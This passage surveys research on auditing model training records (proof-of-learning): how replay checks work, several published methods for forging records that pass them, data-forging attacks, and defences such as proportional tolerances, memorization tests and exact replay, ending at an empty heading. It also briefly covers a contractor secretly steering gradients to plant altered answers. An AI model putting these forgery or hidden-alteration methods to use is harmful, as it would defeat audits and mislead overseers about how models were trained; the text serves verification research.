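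An auditor who replays only a small part of the run can still see much of the data. If every example is equally likely to be in a checked batch, replaying one step per epoch reveals about 40 per cent of the dataset over 200 epochs. Replaying one 39-step segment per epoch repeats a tenth of the training but reveals practically every example. A trainer with confidential data may object.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who knows Q can get around the shortcut by making Q genuine updates in each epoch with a very high learning rate. The auditor then checks those updates instead of the false ones. To counter this, they suggest raising Q, also checking some randomly chosen updates, or testing the model's performance during the run, since such large updates would probably damage it.

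Fang and colleagues explain that checking only some updates would be safe if, whenever any update in the record is false, at least one of the checked updates is false too. Nobody knows how to choose a small set of updates with this property, and choosing the largest ones does not guarantee it. Size is an especially poor guide to secret alteration, because a developer who trains on a few undeclared documents may produce updates of ordinary size, which the auditor would never select. Random selection would at least give every update some chance of being checked.

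### Running training backwards

A forger with a finished model could try to build its history in reverse, by finding weights from which one training step leads to the final ones, then repeating this until the weights look random. For each step the forger has to find the earlier weights Wₜ₋₁ that satisfy

Wₜ₋₁ − η · g(Wₜ₋₁) = Wₜ

In the one-weight model this is easy. The gradient on example B is 8w − 16, so a final weight of 2.12 gives the equation w − 0.1 × (8w − 16) = 2.12, and w = 2.6. But small errors grow. A final weight of 2.13 would give w = 2.65, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.05 after one backward step.

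No formula gives the earlier weights of a deep network, so the forger has to guess them, compute the gradient there and check whether the step leads to the right weights. Confirming even a correct first guess takes one gradient calculation, which is most of the computation in a training step. Jia and colleagues conclude that reversing a step takes at least as much computation as performing it. In their experiments, it took at least ten times as many gradient calculations.

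The forger might save work by taking fewer, larger steps. In tests on LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the error grew quickly after a few steps at learning rates above 0.0001. Reversing 50 steps of the two ResNets gave average errors of 0.048 and 0.016 of the reference distance, too large for a tolerance of 0.01. The weights at the start of these reversed records also failed the test for randomness.

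These results support a narrow conjecture, which Jia and colleagues could not prove, that reversing a training sequence with numerical equation-solving methods always takes at least as much computation as training the same model. The conjecture does not rule out other ways of producing a valid record from the final weights with less computation. Fang and colleagues looked for such methods. In one test, they updated a model on each training example separately, and no example moved it closer to the target weights. But they regard the general question as open.

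Even a proof of the conjecture would be of limited use against a developer, who already has the true record and can alter it without reversing the training. The proof also would not apply to a forger who invents checkpoints close enough together to keep the errors within the tolerance.

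## Forged records that pass the replay check

In 2021, the same year Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, researchers forged records that passed the replay check. The first successful forgeries exploited the auditor's tolerance for rounding differences.

### Altered training data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, adapted the idea of adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to see that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues instead changed images to control what happens when a model trains on them. Their forger has a stolen model and its training data, but not the training record. The original scheme explicitly allowed for a thief who could modify the data.

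In the first attack, the forger briefly trains a new model and then tries to alter one batch so that a single training step leads to the stolen weights. This failed on CIFAR-10, where the error was 0.28 of the reference distance after about as much computing time as honest training takes, compared with 0.03 for an honest record.

Their other two attacks succeeded. The forger invents a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, each closer to the previous one than the tolerance, and alters the training images so that the model already predicts them almost perfectly. Training on these images hardly moves the weights, so when the auditor replays a segment, the result stays close to the starting checkpoint. The next recorded checkpoint is also close to that point, so the segment passes. The starting weights pass the randomness test because it measures the overall spread of values, not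 which weight holds which value. A forger can therefore arrange random values so that they already lie fairly near the stolen model.

Altering the images takes a lot of computation. In one of the two successful attacks, the forger alters each batch separately. Each step of the forged record then needs about 31 gradient calculations, compared with one in honest training, so the forger saves work only if the record has far fewer steps. In the other attack, the forger alters all the batches in a segment together, which in theory divides the computation by the number of steps in the segment. The experiments saved less than this because the batches did not all fit in memory at once. The table shows how many steps a forged record could have while still passing the check and taking less time than honest training. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and the researchers used ten of its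 classes.

| Dataset | Steps in the honest run | Forged steps, batches altered singly | Forged steps, batches altered together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

On ImageNet the forged record could be almost as long as the real one, so an auditor cannot rely on a minimum length to catch the forger.

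Zhang and colleagues concede that an auditor who knew the dataset could easily defeat the attack by checking the data for changes. They argue that ownership disputes often lack such an auditor, for example when two hospitals share patient data and both later claim the same model. They also suggest a tighter tolerance late in training, when replaying honest training produces smaller errors, but admit that a forger could get around this by placing the later checkpoints closer together.

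### Who chooses the checkpoint interval

Fang and colleagues, who include several of the original scheme's inventors, replied that these attacks worked only against a weakened version of it. They could not get the first attack to converge either. Their explanation is that a CIFAR image contains 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 changes 270,000 weights, so altered images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. That comparison is less decisive for a whole batch, since 128 images contain about 393,000 numbers, and both teams' failure to make the attack converge is better evidence against it.

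The successful attacks relied on long intervals between checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and assumed a tolerance of a tenth of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues reduced both the interval and the tolerance tenfold, the attack no longer converged. They argue that the auditor should set the interval and can block the attack by choosing a short one.

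Jia and colleagues had recommended saving one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, so an auditor who followed that advice would still have been vulnerable to forged records. Shortening the interval to ten steps also means storing 7,800 checkpoints instead of 200.

### Steps smaller than the tolerance

Fang and colleagues then found a forgery that takes much less computation and works at any checkpoint interval. It exploits the check's fixed tolerance, since any step much smaller than the tolerance passes.

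Suppose the auditor of the one-weight model accepts errors up to 0.1. A forger with a stolen weight of 3 submits a record that starts at 2 and rises by 0.05 per segment, with a declared learning rate close to zero. When the auditor replays the first segment, the weight stays at 2, which is within 0.1 of the recorded 2.05. The other 19 segments pass in the same way, and the record reaches 3 without any training.

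In tests of this attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a tolerance of 0.008 of the reference distance, the forged records passed even though the auditor replayed every segment. That tolerance is too loose to stop the forger, because 125 steps of that size would cover the whole reference distance, and a record with one checkpoint per epoch already has 200 segments. If the auditor lowers the tolerance, the forger can take smaller steps, while honest records start to fail.

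Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, which are single runs of the model on its input. An honest training step takes about three, so a segment of ten steps takes 30. Inventing a checkpoint takes at most one. Altering the images for a ten-step segment with Zhang and colleagues' method, using ten rounds of changes, takes over 4,000 forward passes if the forger alters each batch separately and about 430 if the forger alters them together. Inventing checkpoints also requires no access to the training data, because the auditor's replay hardly moves the weights whatever data is used.

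### Checks that the forger can predict

The second forgery by Fang and colleagues uses the trick that Jia and colleagues had feared. It targets an auditor who replays only the five largest updates in each epoch. The researchers performed five genuine updates per epoch, using a high learning rate to make them the largest, and invented the rest. On both datasets, the auditor replayed only the genuine updates.

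If each segment has ten steps, the forger performs 50 real training steps per epoch instead of 390, about an eighth of the work of honest training. The auditor could counter this by choosing segments at random after the trainer has committed to the record. In this example, 34 of the 39 segments in each epoch are false, so a randomly chosen segment would be false 87 per cent of the time. The auditor would still need a tolerance strict enough to detect the forgery.

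### A tolerance proportional to the update

To stop the tiny steps, Fang and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that shrinks along with the update:

δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded change in the weights over a segment, g′ is the change in the auditor's replay, and the bars denote length. The factor α sets how strict the check is. In the one-weight forgery, the recorded change is 0.05 but the replayed change is almost zero, so the tolerance is also almost zero and the segment fails.

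With α set to 1, this rule rejected both the tiny-step forgeries and those with altered images. In all five runs, it also accepted honestly trained models whose learning rate was 100 times smaller than usual, so it does not simply reject small updates. Nguyen and colleagues use the same idea when they divide the error by the distance moved.

The rule also limits how far the recorded update can point away from the replayed one. If α is 1, the difference between the two must be shorter than either, so the angle between them must be under 60 degrees. This catches a thief whose replayed updates barely change the weights, but a developer could turn a real update almost 60 degrees towards an undeclared goal and still pass. With α at 0.1, the limit is about 6 degrees, though honest replays on different hardware might then fail.

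Fang and colleagues do not claim that their rule is optimal. They prove that for any share of honest updates the auditor wants to accept, say 99 per cent, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts that share. They also prove that there is a largest tolerance that lets through no more than a chosen share of forged updates. If the first is larger than the second, no tolerance meets both requirements. The proof does not give either value, because both depend on hardware, software and what the forger does.

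### What a guarantee would require

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove this kind of check secure, because a proof would need three things that learning theory lacks.

A model of training noise would show how much an honest replay can differ from the record at each point in a run. Without one, the auditor has to choose the tolerance by experiment.

A proof would also need a way to choose a subset of updates that contains a false update whenever the record does. Fang and colleagues argue that such a method would have to account for how updates depend on each other, whereas the largest-updates rule selects updates only by their size.

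Finally, someone would have to show that knowing a model's final weights does not let a forger produce a valid record, in which every update is genuine, with little computation. A valid record would pass the replay check at any tolerance, whichever segments the auditor chose. For simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, honest training always ends there, so a thief who trains from scratch reaches the stolen weights. Deep networks have many possible end points, and nobody knows whether being given one of them helps to find a short sequence of genuine updates that reaches it.

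Fang and colleagues tried to find such a route. They generated artificial training data to draw a new model towards the stolen one, but improving the model on that data often moved it further away. They also tried an optimizer that combined past updates to approach the stolen weights. The distance fell steadily but was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training takes. They believe no method that needs little computation exists at present, but acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule one out.

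They did prove that a cheap valid record would have to be unusual. Suppose honest runs cost $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $5. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one run in 100 can cost $50 or less. An honest trainer would need at least 109 attempts for a two-in-three chance of a run that cheap. So a forger who regularly produced valid records at half price would be producing records of a kind that honest training rarely produces, and an auditor might be able to use that as a warning sign.

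### Committing to data and seeds first

If the trainer publishes commitments to the data, settings and random seed before training, a forger can't use altered images, because altering them requires knowing the final weights. A random value that nobody could know in advance is still needed to show that the training came after the commitment.

Committing to the data does not stop the tiny-step forgery, which works with any data. Committing to the settings helps more, since an auditor who reads them would notice a learning rate near zero throughout the run. A fixed seed prevents the forger from choosing the starting weights. But if the tolerance stays fixed, invented checkpoints can still lead from the required start to the stolen model, so the auditor also needs the proportional rule or an exact replay.

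If the chips' arithmetic is also reproducible to the last digit, training becomes a calculation with one correct result, and no model of noise is necessary. It also doesn't matter whether the stolen weights reveal a route that takes little computation, because only one route is valid and it leads to one set of weights. There would still be no proof that calculating the result takes as much work as training, but a developer accused of hiding data has already paid for a training run and gains little from saving that work.

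The auditor still needs to check a representative subset of segments, especially to detect secret alteration. A few random checks will expose a thief's record because almost all of it is false, but a developer may need to falsify only one segment of an otherwise genuine run. Exact replay would expose that segment, but only if the auditor checked it.

### Joined and interpolated runs

A forger can also join two stretches of real training into one record. Jia and colleagues tested such a record, and the largest-updates check found the large jump between the two stretches. Interpolation spreads the jump over many invented checkpoints, each a weighted average of the starting weights and the stolen ones. Making these checkpoints takes far less time than training. A replay with a fixed tolerance may accept them, but the proportional rule rejects them.

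Interpolation is even more useful to a forger when the auditor cannot replay the training, as in schemes that keep the training data private and check only statistics of the checkpoints. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, defeated one such scheme by training the stolen model on wrongly labelled images towards the original starting weights, then reversing the order of the checkpoints. The forger needs to know those starting weights, which is a stronger assumption than the scheme had made.

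The scheme measures six properties of a record. On CIFAR-10, with a checkpoint every five epochs, the honest and forged records gave the same result on five of them. The sixth is the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints. Under the scheme, this should be smaller in an honest record, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forgery.

Chang and colleagues also consider a forger who adds a loss term that pulls the weights towards those of the stolen model, so the run reaches them in fewer epochs. Since the submitted program contains the extra term, a replay reproduces every checkpoint. Jia and colleagues had excluded such programs, but an auditor can enforce that only if they can read the code, and Chang and colleagues assume that the trainer submits a program that is hard to inspect. Liu and Sharma's proposed cap on program length should help, because the program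 has to include the stolen weights.

### Schemes that settle ownership only

Chang and colleagues propose a defence that tests how much information about real data a record contains. The auditor adjusts artificial images until training on them follows stretches of the recorded run, then trains three new models on those images and measures the models' accuracy on real test images. Checkpoints from honest training should contain more information about the data and so yield more useful images. The auditor decides between rival claimants by choosing the one whose images produce the most accurate models.

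The researchers tested this with three networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using seven forged records in each case. With 500 artificial images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, the honest record always scored highest, with accuracy 7 to 41 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best forgery's. But with 10 or 100 images on CIFAR-10, a forgery scored highest whenever the test gave a result. The record with the extra pull towards the stolen model was the hardest to distinguish in five of the six cases. Chang and colleagues leave large language models to future work because most methods for making such artificial data are designed for images.

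This method addresses only ownership. It ranks competing records but sets no threshold for accepting a single record, and a developer facing an audit usually has no rival claimant. A developer who trained on the declared data plus some hidden documents would also produce checkpoints that contain a lot of information about real data.

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses watermarks instead of replay. These are patterns in the weights that someone with the right key can detect. The method divides training into stretches of one or more epochs. A hash of the weights at the end of one stretch, combined with a secret number from the auditor, determines the watermark that the trainer must embed during the next. The auditor checks that the watermark is present and that the model performs well on a public test. The check took less than 13 per cent of the time needed to produce the record,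 and the auditor never sees the training data.

Deng and colleagues say that a thief who forges such a record by retraining every checkpoint to replace the watermarks needs 1.1 to 4 times as much computation as producing an honest one. They also tried overwriting selected weights, which took 11 to 345 seconds, compared with 991 to 25,443 seconds for honest training. They count this attack as a failure because the models' accuracy became unstable and over 90 per cent of the original watermark survived. These results cover only two attacks, and a cleverer one might take less computation.

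Making forgery harder also does not stop a developer from hiding data, because the developer holds the keys and can embed every watermark correctly while training on any data. Deng and colleagues assume that the trainer may exaggerate the amount of work but will not corrupt the training. Their scheme therefore offers evidence of effort and ownership, but not of which data produced the model. It also adds random noise to some of the weights after each stretch of training, which would complicate a later replay unless the trainer recorded the noise.

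### Making forgery unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* tries to ensure that a trainer who wants only to earn money does best by training honestly, which is a more modest aim than preventing every forgery. The scheme assigns the random seed. After the trainer has committed to all the stages (each one or more epochs long), the auditor secretly picks which ones to repeat.

Suppose training costs $100 and the reward is $200, so an honest trainer earns $100. A trainer who fakes a tenth of the stages spends $90. If the auditor checks one stage at random, the trainer has a 90 per cent chance of getting the reward and an expected profit of $90. If the auditor checks ten stages, the chance of passing falls to about 35 per cent and the trainer can expect to lose $20. In both cases the trainer would earn more by training honestly, even if there is no fine for cheating.

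Auditors also need an incentive to do the checks. If nobody cheats, an auditor who is paid per report earns the most by approving every record without checking it. The scheme has the trainer use a different assigned seed in some secretly chosen stages, and it pays auditors for finding those stages. In tests with small image models, one in five stages had such a seed. Five auditors checked each run, and each checked 50 of the 1,000 stages, which took 6.1 per cent of the training time.

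The paper reports that the scheme stopped the earlier attacks because assigned seeds replaced the tolerance. But a seed fixes the batches, not the order in which a chip adds numbers. The experiments ran on one computer, so they do not show whether an auditor with different hardware would get matching weights. For that case, the paper suggests high numerical precision and a very small tolerance.

The incentive also depends on the trainer gaining nothing from a false record except saved work. If a trainer alters one stage out of 1,000 and an auditor checks 50, the chance of detection is 5 per cent, so the expected loss on a $200 reward is $10. A hidden alteration is then profitable if it is worth more than about $10.50 to the trainer. A fine would raise that threshold, but on a blockchain the trainer has to deposit the money in advance, which limits how large the fine can be. The paper acknowledges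 that a trainer may have outside reasons to want an incorrect model. It suggests adding methods that detect anomalies in training, but leaves the details to future research.

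## Testing whether the declared data was the data used

An auditor who replays a step can confirm that the recorded batch leads to the next checkpoint, but another batch might lead there too. In the one-weight model, training on x = 3, y = 7 moves the weight by the same amount as training on x = 1, y = 5. If large models allow similar swaps, a trainer could keep every genuine checkpoint and falsify only the list of data, which researchers call data forging.

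### Swapping examples in a genuine record

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers developers who must remove a person's data from a trained model, usually because of privacy law. The rigorous way is to retrain without the data, which is expensive. A dishonest developer could instead leave the model unchanged and produce a training record that omits the data.

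Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder paints it to look like another friend's and denies ever having used the first friend's. The castle stays as it was, and the builder, who already has photographs of its construction, needs to retouch only a few of them.

To forge a batch, the developer draws many random batches from the rest of the dataset, computes the gradient of each and keeps the one whose gradient is closest to the original batch's. This can work because a batch's gradient is an average over its examples, and different sets of examples can have similar averages. Under the definition in *zkUnlearner* (2025), the replacement doesn't need to contain the same number of examples as the original. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of checkpoints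 can prove that a model never trained on a particular example. A developer can prove only that it ran a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can inspect how the procedure ran.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies the method to disputes over whether a particular item was in the training data. If a membership inference test correctly identified someone's photograph as training data, the developer could reply with a forged record in which the same model comes from a dataset without the photograph. Kong and colleagues produced such records for at least 98.8 per cent of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for unusual images, because nothing else in the dataset had a similar effect on the model.

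### Forged batches compared with rounding noise

Whether these forgeries succeed depends on the auditor's tolerance. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the earlier papers never compared the errors of forged batches with those of honest replays. Their own comparison used four small networks for tables, images and text, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights.

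Researchers replayed honest training one step at a time and measured the error as the Euclidean distance between the replayed and recorded weights. With ordinary four-byte numbers, the largest error was about 10⁻⁶ and hardly varied with batch or model size. Two-byte numbers gave larger errors, up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ in the bfloat16 format. Replaying on a different type of GPU typically increased the error about tenfold.

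The forged batches did much worse. The table compares their errors with the largest honest error for the same network:

| What the forger replaces | Number format | Error relative to the largest honest error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole batch | Four-byte, or two-byte float16 | at least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | about 100 times larger |
| One example in 2,000 | Four-byte | about 10 to 100,000 times larger |
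| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | the same size to 10 times larger |

Suliman and colleagues conclude that an auditor who has measured the honest error can detect all existing attacks. But the last row is less reassuring, because developers usually train large language models in bfloat16 or coarser formats and with very large batches, where replacing one example among thousands changes the average gradient very little.

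Forgery is also harder early in training. An example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, and the forger can easily replace it with another such example, but early gradients are larger and good substitutes are harder to find. In a run with many epochs, the forger has to replace the example every time it appears, including early on. A language model trained for one epoch sees each document once, unless there are duplicates, so one good forgery might be enough.

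The auditor may also have trouble choosing the tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who sets it at 10⁻⁸ because that is the error when the auditor's GPU reproduces its own training. An honest trainer with a different type of GPU could then fail, because errors between the two types reached 10⁻⁶ in the paper's tests.

### Batches with exactly the same gradient

A forger who found a different batch with exactly the same gradient would pass at any tolerance. Suliman and colleagues prove that no such batch exists when batches contain one example and the model is a fully connected classifier (the simplest kind of neural network) with standard labels. The one-weight model lacks this protection because a forger has to match only one gradient value.

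If a batch is large enough compared with the network's first layer, infinitely many altered versions of it have exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues built one from 32 handwritten digits for a network with eight hidden units, with an error of about 10⁻⁷. But the altered pixels may not be whole numbers from 0 to 255, as they must be in a real image file. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a match made of valid images, and the researchers conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

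*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions that an auditor can check at a given checkpoint. Meeting them proves that forgery is impossible at that step, and every checkpoint sampled in the paper's experiments met them. Suliman and colleagues note that this analysis covers the existing attacks, which reuse examples from the original dataset, and leaves open whether invented examples could succeed where those attacks fail.

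Invented examples might give themselves away. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how much of the space of possible examples would match a given gradient within a tolerance ε. Under mild conditions, the volume shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values in an example, and r is the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 20, halving the tolerance cuts this bound about a thousandfold. Forgery is still possible when the volume is small, because a forger can search for a match instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance. But Dixit and colleagues argue that the matches would be highly atypical data, which statistical tests on the batches could detect. A forger who used ordinary examples to pass those tests would be left with large errors.

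The trainer also needs to be free to choose which examples go into which batch. Deriving the seed from the data removes that freedom, because changing one example changes the whole order. Even so, an auditor who relies on replay will catch a forged batch only by replaying the training step that used it.

### A test based on memorization

Choi and colleagues looked for a test that takes little enough computation for an auditor to run it on every segment. They found that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. A checkpoint therefore contains evidence of the data the model had just trained on.

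To measure the trace, the auditor needs some held-out examples that the trainer has not used for training. In their scheme these are the last examples in the order that the seed fixes, so the trainer cannot choose them. The memorization score of an example d at checkpoint W is

M(d, W) = L̄(W) − L(d, W)

L(d, W) is the loss on d, and L̄(W) is the average loss on the held-out examples. The auditor then looks at how much the score changed over segment i:

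Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that before the segment the average held-out loss is 3.25 and the loss on one document is 3.24, which gives a score of 0.01. After the segment, the held-out loss is 3.20 and the document's loss is 3.10, so the score is 0.10, an increase of 0.09. Measuring against the held-out loss removes the model's general improvement and leaves what is particular to this document.

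One document is weak evidence, because some texts become easier to predict by chance. The auditor therefore samples documents from the segment and counts how many have a change above the median for the whole training data. If the declared order is false, about half should be above the median, and the chance of finding at least 70 out of 100 would be about one in 25,000. The auditor can combine the counts from all the checkpoints, so each checkpoint needs only a small sample.

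### How much data the trainer could have skipped

Choi and colleagues use the same scores to put an upper limit on the share of a segment's data that the trainer left out. The auditor finds the value of Δ that 10 per cent of the held-out examples fall below. Few documents that the model trained on should fall below this value, but about 10 per cent of skipped documents should, because they should score like held-out ones.

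Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 documents from an honest segment and four (0.4 per cent) fall below the mark, compared with 10 per cent of the held-out examples. Dividing 0.4 by 10 gives 0.04, so the trainer skipped at most about 4 per cent of the data. If the trainer had secretly skipped half of the documents, about 50 of the 500 skipped documents in the sample would fall below the mark, along with two of the 500 that the model trained on. That would be 5.2 per cent of the sample, and dividing 5.2 by 10 gives 0.52.

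In general, if the trainer skipped a share κ of the segment, then

λ = F(declared) / F(held-out) ≥ κ

where F is the share of examples below the mark. The inequality holds because the skipped examples alone contribute κ × F(held-out) to the top of the fraction, and the rest can only add to it. In practice both shares come from samples, so the limit is an estimate. A high λ is not proof of cheating either, since an honest segment that left only a weak trace would also have one. Choi and colleagues treat it as a reason to replay the segment.

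The auditor has to compute four sets of losses for each segment: on the declared sample before the segment, on the same sample after it, on the held-out examples, and on a sample of the training data as a whole. Computing the loss on a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it. With samples of 1 per cent, the total is 4 × 1 per cent × ⅓, or about 1.3 per cent of the computation for the original run, not counting any replays.

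### The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using a record of 18 segments of 1,000 steps each. A 1 per cent sample of one segment is about 4.9 million tokens. They also examined three models from Pythia, a family of language models whose makers published the exact order of the training data. These had 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights.

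In the honest GPT-2 run, the average memorization score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern persisted through a second epoch on the same data in a new order, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the checkpoints with a false order. It was clearer in larger models. In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, 0.1 per cent of the data was enough to show the pattern, which was still clear at the end of training but had become faint by that point in the smallest Pythia model. This trend is encouraging for audits of frontier models, although they are much larger than 1 billion weights.

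Choi and colleagues then tried several kinds of false training record. In one, they joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, as Jia and colleagues had found with image models. The losses also showed the join, because the checkpoints after it had no trace of any earlier segment, whereas a genuine checkpoint retains a weak trace of many.

To create an interpolated record, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for five checkpoints and invented the rest by averaging. They could space the invented checkpoints so that the validation loss fell as smoothly as in a real run. The memorization pattern was still missing, even with a 1 per cent sample, and it was also missing for the largest of the three Pythia models. A forger could restore the pattern by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the declared data, but Choi and colleagues suggest that this might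 be noticeable because it would move the weights further.

Another test skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data in a segment. In 20 repetitions with a 1 per cent sample, λ consistently distinguished complete segments from those with missing data, even when only 5 per cent was missing. The limit was also tight for the two larger Pythia models, but not for the one with 70 million weights. For the largest model, an honest segment of 5,000 steps still gave a λ of about 0.05, so an auditor could use fewer checkpoints.

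### Added data

The test failed when the trainer used more data than the record declared. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one GPT-2 training segment, either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more data consisting of code from GitHub. The memorization scores of the declared data looked the same as in an honest run because the model had still learned that data as usual. The auditor had no copy of the added data to test.

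Replaying the segment did reveal the added data. Training on the declared data alone produced weights that were measurably further from the recorded checkpoint than the weights from repeated honest runs were from each other. For the smallest Pythia model, replay could detect an addition equal to 1/32 of a segment.

The auditor still has to choose the right segment. The data added to GPT-2's training made the weights move unusually far, which would draw attention to the segment. If the trainer adds data to every segment, none stands out, but replaying almost any of them will reveal the addition. Choi and colleagues therefore have the auditor replay some segments at random as well as the suspicious ones. They concede that their checks would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments. If only one of the 18 segments contains extra data and its weight changes look normal, an auditor who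 replays two at random has an 11 per cent chance of finding it.

A trainer can help hide undeclared data by skipping some declared data. If the trainer replaces 5 per cent of a segment with code instead of adding the code on top, the segment contains the usual amount of data and the weights may move a normal distance. The limit on skipped data should then rise above 5 per cent, which would mark the segment for replay. A much smaller replacement would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between segments. Data forging is also a replacement, since the model trained on a document that the record omits instead of the one listed in its place, but a swap of one document is far too small for a sampled test to detect. The auditor is even less likely to notice the few documents that a backdoor may require.

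A trainer might also change the weights without adding documents. Su and colleagues simulated a contractor who pushes the gradients in a chosen direction to change selected answers while keeping the model's benchmark scores nearly the same. The attack evaded the memorization test and the original proof-of-learning check in at least one setting each. Their own replay method, which compares gradients, caught it in every setting they tried. They argue that signs that a model was exposed to the declared data do not show that the trainer followed the declared procedure.

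### Showing use and showing absence

The memorization test measures whether the model got better at predicting a particular text, so the auditor needs that text. If λ is 0.02, at most about 2 per cent of the declared data is missing from training. That value is possible whether the trainer secretly added nothing, a thousand documents or a billion tokens. Testing a larger sample of the declared data makes λ more precise but gives no information about undeclared data.

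An auditor with a specific suspicion can do somewhat better. For example, an auditor who suspects that the trainer used the questions from a public benchmark can compute the model's loss on them at every checkpoint and look for a sudden drop. A drop would be evidence of undeclared training, although similar material in the declared data might also cause one. The absence of a drop would be evidence only that the trainer didn't use those exact questions, since the trainer could have used paraphrases of them or other data the auditor didn't think to test.

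Replay avoids this problem because the auditor doesn't need to know what was added. If retraining from one checkpoint on the declared data alone reproduces the next checkpoint to within the tolerance, any undeclared influence on that segment must be no larger than the tolerance. So replay can provide evidence that there was no undeclared influence, but only for the segments replayed and only for influences larger than the tolerance.

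### Finding the data order in a finished model

The memorization test needs the trainer to supply saved checkpoints. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method, which correlates a model's predictions with the order of the training data, needs only the finished model and the declared order.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it statistically significant. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in 10²² tries. Some passages are easier to predict than others regardless of order, which adds noise. Comparing the probabilities with those from an unrelated model removes much of this noise and cuts the number of passages needed about tenfold.

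The traces last surprisingly long. In a model from OLMo, another openly documented family, Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect the order of the first epoch after training had continued for another 2.3 trillion tokens. They also suggest that developers who want to keep most of their data private could disclose the order of only a part, such as the Wikipedia articles. An auditor could then confirm that the model was trained on those articles in that order.

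### A model whose documentation named the wrong dataset

The same method found an apparently false declaration about a widely used research model. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its documentation page for one of them, *pythia-12b-deduped-v0*, describes two models of each size, one trained on the standard Pile and the other on a version without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that pythia-2.8b-deduped had apparently been trained on the standard version. So strong a match with the standard order would arise by chance with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. They do not suggest that anyone intended to deceive.

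*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes a later attempt to check this by replay. The author started from the published initial checkpoint, trained on each version of the Pile and measured the distance to a published checkpoint. The original run used 64 GPUs, and the author had at most 16. Each GPU therefore had to process its share of a batch in several pieces and add up the results, which changed the order of the additions. The table gives the distances for three set-ups:

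| Pieces per GPU (originally 1) | Distance with the standard Pile | Distance with the declared version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

The standard Pile came closer in every set-up, but changing the set-up made more difference than changing the dataset. An auditor with a fixed tolerance of 2.8 would have accepted the wrong dataset in the first set-up and rejected the apparently correct one in the third. Only comparing the two datasets on the same machines gave a consistent result.

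As a control, the author replayed a smaller Pythia model that nobody suspected. This time the declared data came closer, with a distance of 113 after 1,000 steps versus 122 for the other version. But after 128 steps, two orders of the declared data gave distances of 3.89 and 3.93, too close to tell which order was right. The author calls the case against the larger model's documentation "convincing but not conclusive".

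Both investigations were easier because the undeclared dataset was public and an obvious candidate. If the model had trained on a private collection, the order test would have shown only that the declared order left no trace. The replay would have produced a single column of distances, and the investigators could not have told whether the wrong data or the wrong number of GPUs had caused them.

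## Exact replay and records of every step

In the Pythia replay, changing how the GPUs divided the work affected the weights more than changing the dataset did. An auditor could avoid confusing the two if both sides' arithmetic agreed to the last bit. An honest replay would then reproduce the recorded weights exactly, and a single differing bit would fail a segment. The tiny-step forgery would no longer work, because it relies on the auditor tolerating small differences. The forged batches that Suliman and colleagues measured would also fail, since even the best of them missed the recorded weights by about as much as rounding noise.

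Exact agreement also lets the auditor compare hashes instead of whole sets of weights. The trainer can publish a 32-byte hash after every step, which adds up to less than 600 KB for an 18,000-step run. The trainer then needs full checkpoints only as restart points.

A mismatch still doesn't show what caused it. An updated software library can change the last digit of a result as easily as an undeclared training document can, so the developer and the auditor have to agree beforehand on everything that affects the arithmetic.

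### Deterministic training on matching machines

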